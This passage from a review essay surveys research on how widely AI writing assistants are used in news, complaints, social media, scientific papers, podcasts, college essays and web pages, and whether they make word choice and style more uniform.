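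The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The share also varied by subject, from 27.7% for weather to 4.3% for war and conflict. Weather reports probably had little individual style to begin with, so AI use in them is weaker evidence of homogenisation than AI use in opinion pieces. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025, more than six times the rate for other articles. Most of their writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians and executives, and established columnists rarely had a piece flagged.

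AI text can also appear in an article that a person wrote. Russell and colleagues describe a local news story that seemed to be written by a person, except for a quotation that the source had apparently generated with AI.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used changes in word frequencies to estimate the AI share of whole collections of text, rather than labelling individual documents. By August 2024, about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator appeared to be AI-assisted, up from a false-positive level of 1.5%. The share was about 24% on one press release service, 16% on another, and nearly 14% in press releases from United Nations country teams. In job advertisements, where the data end in October 2023, it was just under 10% at small firms and 3% to 4% overall.

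Growth had slowed in all four kinds of document by late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that everyone inclined to use an assistant may already have been using one, or that newer models had become harder to detect. Ordinary people write the complaints, often without professional help. The share of complaints written with AI was slightly higher in areas with fewer university graduates, at 19.9% compared with 17.4%. If people in those areas tend to write less like an assistant, they could lose more of their own style by using one.

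For social media, the broadest recent figures come from a browser extension that Pangram Labs launched in April 2026 to check posts as people scroll. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the company collected 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from users who agreed to share their data. The Decoder, a technology news site, published the shares that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026:

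| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

As 404 Media points out, people scrolled past these posts, so they show what people read better than a count of everything published would. But people who install an AI detector may follow unusual accounts, and Pangram sells AI detection. The LinkedIn percentages are higher than the 18% to 23% that the correction gives for Wu and colleagues' posts, perhaps because these posts are more recent or the detectors differ.

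The low figure for short Reddit posts matters because Reddit is the closest of these platforms to a collection of separate communities. The Decoder also reports that 98% of Reddit replies were human-written. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024 and found the least AI text in discussion communities. The monthly share of AI-written comments never exceeded 1.3% in the politics community, but reached 6.3% in r/askscience, a science question-and-answer community.

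These estimates are cautious. La Cava and colleagues excluded shorter comments, which left 9 million of the 38 million they had collected, and counted a comment only if the detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being AI text. Some human-written comments may still have been counted. The highest share, 8.5%, was in a community for teenagers in February 2023, but the researchers report consistently high rates there throughout the study period, which began before ChatGPT's release.

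Uneven adoption makes the effect on variety hard to predict. In the five-community example, variance between communities increased when only the community already closest to the assistant's style adopted the assistant. Similarly, LinkedIn and Reddit could grow further apart while posts within LinkedIn grow more alike.

### How often people publish the output unchanged

All of these estimates count texts that AI had some part in writing, but the argument is about people publishing an assistant's text verbatim, which could have a much larger effect. Suppose people use assistants for 24% of the texts in every community. If the assistants wrote all of those texts in full, in a single style, the variance between communities would fall by about 42%. If they only polished people's drafts, moving each one 12% of the way towards that style (the median in the rewriting tests), it would fall by only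 about 6%.

The share of AI text that also contains human writing is poorly measured. The newspaper audit provides the most direct evidence, because its detector distinguished articles that appeared to be entirely AI-generated from those in which some passages looked human. Of the 17,059 flagged articles, 57.3% appeared entirely AI-generated and 42.7% were mixed. At the three national papers, about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed, so well-known outlets seem to publish few pieces that are entirely AI-generated. Mixed text was rarer among Graphite's articles. One of its detectors labelled only 6.4% of all articles as mixed, and another found AI-assisted text in only 1.9%, although about half of recent articles were primarily AI-generated.

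A page labelled "fully AI-generated" was not necessarily published as the model wrote it. An editor could have corrected names and cut two paragraphs without changing the label, or an assistant could have rewritten a person's own draft so thoroughly that nothing in it looked human. Graphite did not test its detectors on AI drafts that people had then edited. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on documents where they knew what proportion of the words came from a model. Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents with less than 25% AI-written words, while Binoculars missed more than half of those with over 75%. Some flagged pages may therefore consist mostly of a person's own sentences.

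Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled human. This suggests that many newspapers publish AI text without much checking, though an editor can rework the prose and still miss a wrong date.

Self-reports suggest that people use AI more to edit text than to generate it. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which over half of journalists used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text directly. This fits the ChatGPT data, in which about two thirds of writing requests concerned text the user had supplied. But neither source shows what people did with the result, and published articles seldom disclose AI use. In a sample of 200 flagged newspaper articles, only 7 authors did so.

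None of these studies compared a published text with the assistant's draft. Researchers could do so if volunteers shared their conversations with an assistant and the posts or articles that resulted. They could then count how many of the assistant's sentences survived unchanged and how many of the writer's own sentences the assistant had replaced. Padmakumar and He could measure this in their essay experiment because their software recorded every keystroke, but their participants were not writing for publication. People might edit more carefully when their name will appear on the text, or less carefully when they have many more posts to write that day.

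## Word counts: which expressions spread and which retreated

Detectors seldom show which features of a text led them to flag it. Counting words is cruder, but it shows which expressions became more common after ChatGPT's release and which later declined. Researchers have counted words mostly in scientific papers, which are available in large, dated archives.

### How to measure a surplus of words

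Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They took 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and calculated the share that contained each word in each year. To predict a word's share in 2024, they extended its latest trend by two years:

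expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word had been declining, the projection kept it at its 2022 share, because extending the decline would have exaggerated any later rise. It excluded data from 2023 because assistants could already have affected word use that year.

A word's surplus is either the ratio of its actual share of abstracts to its expected share or the difference between the two. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The difference is more useful for a common word such as "potential", whose share was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If assistants added the word to those extra abstracts, they were used on at least 5.2% of all abstracts in 2024. The real figure is probably higher, because an assistant can rewrite an abstract without adding "potential". Ten common words together, including "crucial" and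 "insights", gave a minimum of 13.4%, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, up to 190 words a year passed the researchers' threshold for a surplus. Nearly all of them were about the subject, such as "respiratory" or "lockdown", so the new disease can explain their spread. In 2024, 454 words passed the threshold, and 379 of those were style words such as "showcasing", which a new disease can't explain. Two thirds of the style words were verbs.

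Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the estimate. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their collection contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The surplus is 17 points. But a third of the abstracts that assistants worked on would have contained "these" anyway, and those add nothing to the surplus. Even if every abstract that an assistant touched ended up with the word, the share of such abstracts would have to be:

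(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%

With larger sets of words, the estimate rises to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The 89% includes every paper in which researchers seem to have used an assistant for any part of the text. Among random passages of about 255 words, the share was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections, so much of the text in those papers may still be the researchers' own.

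These estimates depend on extending a trend from 2018–2022 to the end of 2025, a projection that becomes less reliable each year, and on counting every surplus word as a sign of AI editing. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a "crucial" written by an assistant from one written by a researcher who picked up the word by reading, although they expect such borrowing to be much rarer and slower.

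### Other fields and other languages

A word can also spread because the subject has changed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* separates the two causes by comparing real papers with machine rewrites. It covers 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release, and 3,000 paragraphs from the earlier period that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was asked to improve. In the later papers, formal words such as "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common relative to "use", "good" and "then". Many of the general words that changed in frequency in the real papers also changed in the rewrites. Technical words mostly did not, so the rise of "prompt", for instance, probably reflects a change in what these researchers study.

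Authors may have a reason to keep the new style, since it may please even reviewers who say they dislike AI writing. Twenty researchers compared pairs of original and rewritten paragraphs on a scale where 0 meant no preference and 2 the strongest. On average they preferred the rewrites by 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and only 0.12 for authenticity. The preference for trustworthiness could have been due to chance. Yet the five participants who were interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing.

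In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) looked for AI-associated words in news writing. Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 or 2021 in each language, cut each sentence in half, and gave the first half to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Juzek then compared the model's ending with the journalist's. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones.

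Similar words were overused in many of the other languages. A verb meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" was among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, from Finnish to Chinese. Nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" were on the list in 20 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. The model may have acquired these preferences in post-training, mainly from English, and carried them over to words with similar meanings in other languages.

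Juzek then checked how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8. On average, their frequency rose by 15.1%, while that of comparison words, which the model and journalists used equally often, fell by 4.5%. Changes in individual languages ranged from a rise of 89% in Romanian to a fall of 33% in Persian. The average is more informative than the figure for any one language because the mix of news sources also changed from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this. The average also depends on the length of the list: with 50 words per language, the rise was 9.9%. The list largely reflects OpenAI's models. Its ranking of words agreed well with one from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only moderately with one from Google's Gemini.

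The words became rarer in some languages, including Korean, where their frequency fell by 22%. But the news data end in 2024, when the change in Korean had barely begun, according to Lee's study of 398,296 Korean journal abstracts up to August 2026. Lee found no surplus in 2023, a first rise in late 2024 and a steep one in 2025. In 2026, a formal verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%. A plain verb meaning "look into" fell to a quarter of its expected frequency, so assistants seem to have displaced ordinary words as well as adding elaborate ones.

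Lee also ran the method on years before ChatGPT, when any surplus must be a false alarm. The largest was 2.2 percentage points, far below the 16.1 points for "suggest". Changes of topic explain part of the wider shift. An estimate based on a large set of words was that assistants had worked on at least 33% of the 2026 abstracts, but the figure fell to 14.7% when the set was limited to words that three language models all classified as stylistic.

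The new words also tend to appear together. Among the 2026 abstracts, 7.3% of those with at least one of the rising Korean words also used a particular older, plain verb, compared with 12.7% of those with none. If writers were picking up new words one at a time, old and new words should appear together more often. An assistant that rewrites a whole abstract would produce this separation, but Lee notes that an author who had adopted the entire formal style would too. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) reports a similar pattern in English, with biomedical papers that use one AI-associated term becoming much more likely to use others.

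### The fall of "delve"

Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve", the most famous AI-associated word, became much less frequent in arXiv abstracts soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) reports that "delve" fell in PubMed abstracts from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in the first quarter of 2025.

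The longest record comes from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026. "Delve" rose from 7 uses per million words in 2022 to 64 in 2024, then fell to 6 in 2026. The rise was nearly as large in papers that never mention language models, so quotations of AI output can't account for it. "Intricate", "realm", "unveil" and "showcase" rose and fell in the same way. But "underscore" went from 12 uses per million to 83 and then to 123, and "emphasize", "nuance" and "enhance" also stayed up.

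Of 17 words that other researchers had proposed as signs of AI writing, 11 had more than doubled in frequency in CHI papers by 2024, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026. Holzwarth and colleagues, who used a much longer list, found that AI use in biomedical papers was still rising at the end of 2025, whereas the 2024 list alone would suggest that researchers were giving up assistants.

One explanation for the decline of "delve" is that writers learned to recognise the word and deleted it. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors now choose among an assistant's outputs or edit them. This fits the timing, and it explains why "significant" did not decline, since the word is too ordinary to seem suspicious. It fits "underscore" less well, because that word kept rising even though researchers had listed it alongside "delve". However, "underscore" never became as notorious outside research.

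The other explanation is that newer models use different words, so even writers who have never heard of the problem stop publishing the old ones. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had several OpenAI models edit human texts for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since revised with data up to April 2026). The early models strongly favoured "delve", while GPT-5 favoured it much less. In the Korean data, too, the expressions typical of 2024 models became less common as later models arrived, and so did their counterparts in the English abstracts of the same articles.

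Both causes probably contributed, but they came too close together to separate by date. OpenAI made a new model, GPT-4o, free to use in May 2024, only months after the publicity about "delve" began. To separate them, researchers would need to compare the drafts that assistants produced at the time with the published papers. If the drafts still contained "delve" and the papers did not, the authors must have removed it.

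By 2026 the signs of AI writing had shifted from showy words to sentence patterns. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) is about the rise of antithesis in papers on language technology, and its title parodies one form, "rather than". Antithesis is closely related to the "not X but Y" pattern that Boggia counted in Claude's texts. In CHI papers, dashes between words jumped from 1.21 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026, after staying between 0.68 and 1.41 for more than four decades. Kosch and colleagues counted all kinds of dash together, so a typesetting switch from one kind to another can't explain the jump. However, the evidence for it comes from a single year's papers.

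Some of the changes are too small for most readers to notice, and authors who search their drafts for "delve" are unlikely to look for them. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier only on function words, the short grammatical words that carry little subject matter. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, it would identify the later one about 86% of the time. When they divided an earlier six-year period in the same way, the figure was 58%. Recent papers use "across", "into" and "beyond" more often and "of", "a" and "is" less often, partly because authors now write "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface".

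Assistants may not be the only reason for this drift. The share of long words in CHI papers began to climb around 2021, before ChatGPT was available. Kosch and colleagues conclude that assistants accelerated a change already under way.

### Words in unscripted speech

Written text is poor evidence that people imitate assistants, because a model may have written it. Unscripted speech is better evidence.

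*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the abstracts and talks of the same researchers at machine learning conferences. The talks showed some of the same changes in vocabulary, but more weakly. However, speakers often prepare talks in writing and may have used an AI assistant to do so.

Anderson and colleagues compared two sets of conversational podcasts about science and technology, one from before 2022 and one from after, each containing about 11 million words. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common and 6 less common, and the overall increase was moderate but statistically significant. A set of synonyms showed no significant change. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly. The rise in "delve" could have been due to chance. "Align" also rose, but it is a technical term in discussions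 of AI. The *Lex Fridman* podcast supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so its guests could have shifted the totals.

The study by Yakura and colleagues is far larger, with 824,634 podcast episodes. To predict how often speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined other words, ones that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, into a mixture whose past frequency closely followed that of "delve". They then compared the two after ChatGPT's release. The difference between the actual and predicted share of episodes containing "delve" was:

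| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

Usage fell slightly in sports podcasts in the earlier window, and the 9% rise in the general sample was weak. Uptake therefore seems to have begun mainly among people who talk about science, technology, education and business, and who probably encountered ChatGPT's prose most often.

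Of the 36 words that OpenAI's models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common. The rise was clear for 13 of the 28, and the fall was clear for 2 of the 8.

The most obvious rival explanation is that podcasters were reading AI-written scripts. Yakura and colleagues kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers, and trained a program to recognise spontaneous talk from features such as hesitations and repetitions. It was about 90% accurate, so some scripted episodes will have slipped through. A host can also read out AI-written questions and then chat naturally about the answers. But scripts are unlikely to be the main cause, because they should have raised the use of "underscore" along with the other words. Its use grew tenfold in CHI papers but fell in the podcasts.

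Alternatively, these words may already have been spreading, and ChatGPT merely reflected the trend. Anderson and colleagues take this possibility seriously because several of the words had been growing more common in scientific writing for years. The larger study tests it by using a mixture of comparison words that follows each word's earlier trend, and by repeating the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. The most favoured words showed no acceleration at those false dates. A slow trend is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, though ChatGPT may have sped up trends it did not start.

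An experiment in the same study shows that people can pick up words from a chatbot. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything about its vocabulary. Because the synonyms were assigned at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But the test came minutes after the game, the words were everyday ones, and people pick up words from human partners to a similar degree. The experiment makes the podcast findings more plausible but doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

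The later fall of "delve" in speech also helps to explain its fall in writing. In the general podcast sample, its use ended up 35% below the old rate, which suggests that people were avoiding a word they now associated with AI. If they had only stopped seeing it in the output of newer models, their use would probably have returned to the old rate. Han predicted this kind of backlash, but Thejaswi and colleagues' model leaves it out. "Showcase", by contrast, has fallen back to its old level in CHI papers but remains elevated in science and technology podcasts. Some speakers may have adopted the word and kept using it after its use in model output declined, though the comparison is loose because the two groups of people differ.

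### A common word and a common style

A word can spread to every community without making the communities more similar, as the example of the five communities showed. Juzek likewise notes that a model can promote the same ideas in dozens of languages without making those languages more similar overall.

At CHI, vocabulary became more varied while the AI-associated words were spreading. Papers from 2024–2026 scored 18.9% higher than those from 2021–2023 on a measure of how long a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat. But papers with varied vocabularies can still resemble one another, so Kosch and colleagues also measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small, began before ChatGPT and had disappeared by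 2026, when AI use was probably highest. These figures cover only CHI, so they can't show whether its writing has become more like that of other communities.

Holzwarth and colleagues counted how many biomedical papers contained at least one of 251 AI-associated words. Between 2022 and 2025, the share rose from 92% to 96% for countries where most people speak English natively and from 79% to 95% for the rest. The groups did become more alike on this measure, which the researchers describe as strong linguistic convergence. But they chose the words because their use had surged, and the measure does not capture differences in sentence structure, tone or the rest of the vocabulary. It also treats a paper with one such word the same as a paper with fifty. Once nearly every paper in both groups contained at least one, the two percentages had to be close, however much the writing differed.

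## Comparisons of large text collections before and after ChatGPT

Some researchers test whether texts have grown more alike, and not only picked up the same words, by measuring how much the texts from each month or year differ from one another. They compare the results from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These comparisons cover what people wrote outside experiments, and in far larger quantities than any experiment. Their weakness is that ChatGPT reached almost everybody at once, so anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a forum's membership or a university's admissions policy, could produce the same pattern.

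### Variety in complexity, month by month

Alongside their rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of texts from before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 80,238 arXiv abstracts from two branches of computer science and 318,490 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where people write fiction in response to a prompt. They also collected 379,583 articles from Patch, an American network of local news sites with almost 20,000 contributors. All three collections begin in January 2018. The abstracts and stories continue for two years after the release, and the news articles for one.

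The researchers used the same five measures of complexity as in the experiment. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across the texts and averaged the five variances. This average measures variation within each community, so it can't show whether arXiv, Reddit and Patch have become more similar to one another.

The first test looks for a break in the trend. It fits a straight line to the monthly figures from before ChatGPT's release, then estimates whether the figure jumped at the release and whether the slope changed afterwards:

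| Collection | Slope before release | Jump at release | Slope after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (could be chance) | −0.0022 |
| Patch news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0019 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (could be chance) | +0.42 (could be chance) | −0.0023 |

In all three collections, the trend turned downwards or became steeper after the release. The change in slope was statistically significant in each, though only just for Patch (p = 0.049).

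The arXiv abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, so ChatGPT could have accelerated this trend but not started it. The trend became nearly three times as steep after ChatGPT's release, but attributing the change to ChatGPT assumes that the earlier trend would otherwise have continued at a constant rate. If it was already speeding up before 2022, a line with a bend would fit the data better than a straight one even if ChatGPT had no effect. Repeating the test with false release dates, as Yakura and colleagues did for podcasts, would show how often such bends appear by chance.

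Only Patch shows an immediate drop, and it seems too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Contributors could hardly have written a large share of the site's local news with a tool that was a few weeks old. A change in the site's writers or templates could have caused the drop instead. With only a year of later data, a fast decline over several months may also have appeared in the test as a sudden one.

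For the second test, a Granger test, Sourati and colleagues checked whether AI use in earlier months helps to predict variety in later ones. They estimated AI use with the detector Binoculars, then compared a forecast based only on past variety with one that also used the past share of AI text. Even if the second forecast is clearly better, something else could be driving both AI use and variety. Adding AI use improved the forecasts for arXiv and Reddit, but the improvement for Patch could have been due to chance.

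The Reddit result is fragile. The series covers only 83 months, and a standard procedure for choosing how far back the forecast should look selected 20 of them. The model therefore had to estimate 41 coefficients from about 62 usable months, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns in the data. ChatGPT was available for only 24 of the 83 months, so the "AI use" figure for the other months consists almost entirely of false positives.

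Sourati and colleagues suggest that the long lag reflects slower adoption by Reddit's broad public. But slow adoption would delay the rise in AI text itself, and AI-written stories affect variety in the month they appear. A real delay between the rise in AI text and the change in variety would fit imitation better, since readers need time to absorb a style. For Patch, the researchers suggest that editorial standards may have limited the effect, although they chose the site partly because its articles are less regulated than those of larger outlets.

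Text length could distort these results, as it could in the rewriting experiment. Sourati and colleagues left out Reddit texts of fewer than 200 words but reported no further adjustment for length in their methods. If stories became more uniform in length, perhaps because assistants tend to produce similar amounts of text, that alone would lower the measured variance. The problem is probably smaller for abstracts, whose lengths vary less.

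### College application essays

Many American universities ask applicants for a personal statement. These essays suit a before-and-after comparison because thousands of people write the same kind of text every year, and each has a strong reason to sound like an individual.

*Impersonal Statements*, by Moon and colleagues, first described the change in these essays. It covered 83,160 applicants and followed a preregistered analysis plan. After ChatGPT's release, applicants used more varied words to express more similar ideas. The latest version of the research extends the comparison to 372,793 applicants and finds the same pattern. It reports that the sentences within each essay became closer in meaning, so individual essays covered a narrower range of ideas. It also reports that whole essays by different people became closer in meaning, and only this change is homogenisation in the sense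 of different writers becoming more alike.

The shift was strongest among applicants outside the cultural mainstream, whom the later versions describe as racial and linguistic minorities. Their writing may have differed most from the assistant's usual output to begin with, like that of the community that used the phrase least in the earlier example. They may also have used assistants more.

Another possible cause is the US Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling, which restricted the use of race in admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives. If more minority applicants then chose that theme, their essays would have grown more alike even without ChatGPT. A second version of *Impersonal Statements* reports that its checks ruled out earlier trends and effects of the pandemic, but a check for earlier trends can't detect a change that begins between one admissions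 season and the next. The team's controlled experiments are stronger evidence that AI was responsible, because they produced the same split between words and ideas.

In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) analysed 81,663 applications to one selective university from the 2020 to 2024 admissions cycles, using fee waivers to identify applicants from poorer families. In 2020, the poorer applicants used shorter words on average and wrote less complex prose than other applicants. By 2024, the two groups' essays were much the same on these measures.

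Variation between communities fell, but ChatGPT can explain only part of the fall. The deadline for the 2023 cycle came a month after ChatGPT's release, so Lee and colleagues count only the 2024 cycle as post-ChatGPT. The gap had already been shrinking for several years by then, although it shrank faster at the end. Essay coaching or standardised preparation materials could have contributed.

Poorer applicants appeared to use assistants more. In 2024, the estimated AI share of an essay averaged 10.2% for them and 8.0% for others. These figures are probably too high, since the same method gave 3% to 5% for essays from before ChatGPT, but the difference between the groups is clear. About 40% of each group showed no sign of AI use.

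Convergence was also incomplete. Among applicants whose essays showed signs of AI use, richer and poorer applicants used words of almost exactly the same length, but the poorer applicants still had a less varied vocabulary. The more similar style did not bring more equal results either. When estimated AI use was 13% of an essay, a richer applicant's odds of admission were about 11% lower than those of a comparable non-user, and a poorer applicant's were about 22% lower. This is a correlation, and weaker applicants may have relied more on AI, but it is still a reason not to assume that writing more like a privileged group brings that group's advantages.

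### Traces of a first language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first. For example, Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no equivalent of "the" and "a", and researchers who grew up speaking them have tended to use these words less in English. If assistants erase such habits, it should become harder to identify an author's first language from their English writing.

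Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested whether research abstracts still show traces of their authors' first language, or L1. They trained two language models on 1,600 abstracts to recognise eight groups of authors: American and British English speakers, and speakers of French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They inferred each author's language from the author's name and workplace, and kept only papers whose main authors seemed to come from the same country. They then tested the models on other papers about language technology, 400 from each of three periods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

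| Model | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano connect it with a large improvement in machine translation in 2016, when Google released a system based on neural networks. The later decline was not statistically significant for either model.

The smaller measured decline after 2022 doesn't prove that ChatGPT had less effect than better translation. With 400 papers in each period, the margin of error on the change between two periods is nearly 7 percentage points, so the true decline after 2022 could be as large as the earlier one, or zero. Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to writing tools. The models were trained on papers published between 1999 and 2021, so they may have been less accurate on newer topics.

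A separate count of grammatical features suggests more recent convergence. After 2022, the language groups became more alike in their use of articles and subordinate clauses and in the density of their vocabulary. European authors began to use fewer articles, which brought them closer to the East Asian authors, so the groups weren't simply moving towards native English.

The groups also changed by different amounts. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, and both models increasingly failed to recognise British ones. Chinese authors remained about as easy to recognise as before 2016, or became slightly easier. Utami and Sasano speculate that this is because many Chinese researchers use Chinese models. If so, this would be a real case of the earlier example with two assistants, where communities stay different because each chooses its own assistant. But there is no direct evidence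 of which tools these authors used.

Utami and Sasano had models rewrite the same abstracts to isolate the effect of AI assistants. When GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from before 2016, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 73% to 48%, well below its 63% on recent papers. Qwen3 classified many of the rewritten texts as American and correctly identified only 11% of the British ones. Utami and Sasano treat this drop as an upper limit, because real authors don't all run their whole abstract through one model.

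*Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science* (2025) reports stronger evidence of recent change from a much larger collection, 5.65 million scientific articles from 2021 to 2024. It compares how closely AI-assisted and unassisted papers from non-English-speaking countries resemble the writing of US-based authors. After ChatGPT's release, the assisted papers became increasingly similar to the US writing. The effect was strongest for teams whose members all came from one country with a language very different from English.

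The unassisted papers make this comparison more informative than one based only on dates, since a trend affecting all of science should show up in both groups. But authors chose whether to use AI. Those who did may already have been more eager to match American conventions, or may have worked on subjects that American researchers also favour, which would raise the study's embedding scores.

Writing from different countries can converge without becoming less varied overall, as the five-community example showed. In a thesis at the University of Padua, Raccuglia examined more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found no significant homogenisation in vocabulary or overall meaning, although writing styles had shifted.

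### Newly archived web pages

The broadest comparison, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), took monthly samples of English web pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The researchers tested whether pages were more similar in months with more AI text, rather than comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT. Only the first few months of the sample predate ChatGPT. The correlation was 0.47 for similarity of meaning, which was statistically significant, and 0.24 for similarity of style, which was not (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

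The data are too thin to conclude that AI is narrowing what web pages mean but not their style. With 33 months of data, a correlation of 0.24 has a margin of error from about −0.1 to 0.5, so style could be converging as strongly as meaning. It is also unclear how style was measured. The results section describes a comparison of style embeddings, but the methods section describes counting the three-character sequences that two pages share, which would partly reflect the pages' subjects.

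The significant result for meaning may not be due to AI text. The share of AI text rose through most of the period, so it would correlate with anything else that drifted steadily in one direction. For instance, the average similarity could have risen because the Archive gradually saved more shop pages and fewer personal sites.

Dolezal and colleagues also compared AI pages with human ones directly, which avoids the problem of drift. Two AI pages had an average cosine similarity of 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for two human pages. Both figures are very low because random web pages rarely share a subject. The effect on the web as a whole is smaller, because at an AI share of 35%, only about one in eight random pairs of pages would both be AI-written. If an AI page resembles a human page no more than two human pages resemble each other, average similarity rises by about 4%. If the similarity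 of mixed pairs is halfway between the two figures, it rises by about 12%. The difference between AI and human pages may partly reflect what people use AI to write about. A web full of AI-written marketing would score as more uniform even if AI had no effect on how any given subject was covered.

The clearest change in style was in tone. AI pages scored about twice as high as human pages for positive sentiment (0.70 compared with 0.34), and months with more AI text had more cheerful pages. Variety in tone can increase even as the average becomes more positive. For example, if 34% of human pages and 70% of AI pages were cheerful, a web with 35% AI pages would be about 47% cheerful, which is closer to an even mix of cheerful and other pages than a web with only human pages.

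Dolezal and colleagues also surveyed American adults about these changes. Among the roughly 300 people asked each question, 83% leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles are disappearing, and 61% that the range of ideas is shrinking. More people leaned towards agreeing with the claim about style, even though the researchers had weaker evidence for it. Readers may notice a familiar cadence on a single page, but they would have to compare many pages to notice repeated ideas.

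### Where the comparisons agree

The most consistent result is that the vocabulary of individual texts has become richer, or at least no poorer. Application essays and CHI papers both use more varied words. Average scores on Sourati and colleagues' complexity measures rose, and the variance fell.

The evidence points towards a decline in how much texts vary in complexity, but it comes mainly from one study whose results may depend on text length. A large effect would be surprising anyway. Utami and Sasano cite an estimate that 22% of the content in computer science papers was AI-modified. In the rewriting experiment, assistants typically reduced the variance among abstracts by about 21%. If they rewrote 22% of abstracts, the average variance within the rewritten and unrewritten groups would fall by only about 5%, and any difference between the groups' average scores would offset some of that.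 Such a small change could easily go unnoticed in a monthly series.

Results on similarity in meaning depend on the kind of text. Similarity increased in application essays and on the web, but Raccuglia found no significant change in research abstracts. An abstract has to report what its authors did, which leaves an assistant little room to suggest a different topic, whereas an applicant choosing a moment from their life to write about can accept the assistant's idea. This explanation would fit the experiments, where assistants made stories and essays more alike in content. However, the studies of meaning rely on embeddings, and their similarity scores can also depend on text length.

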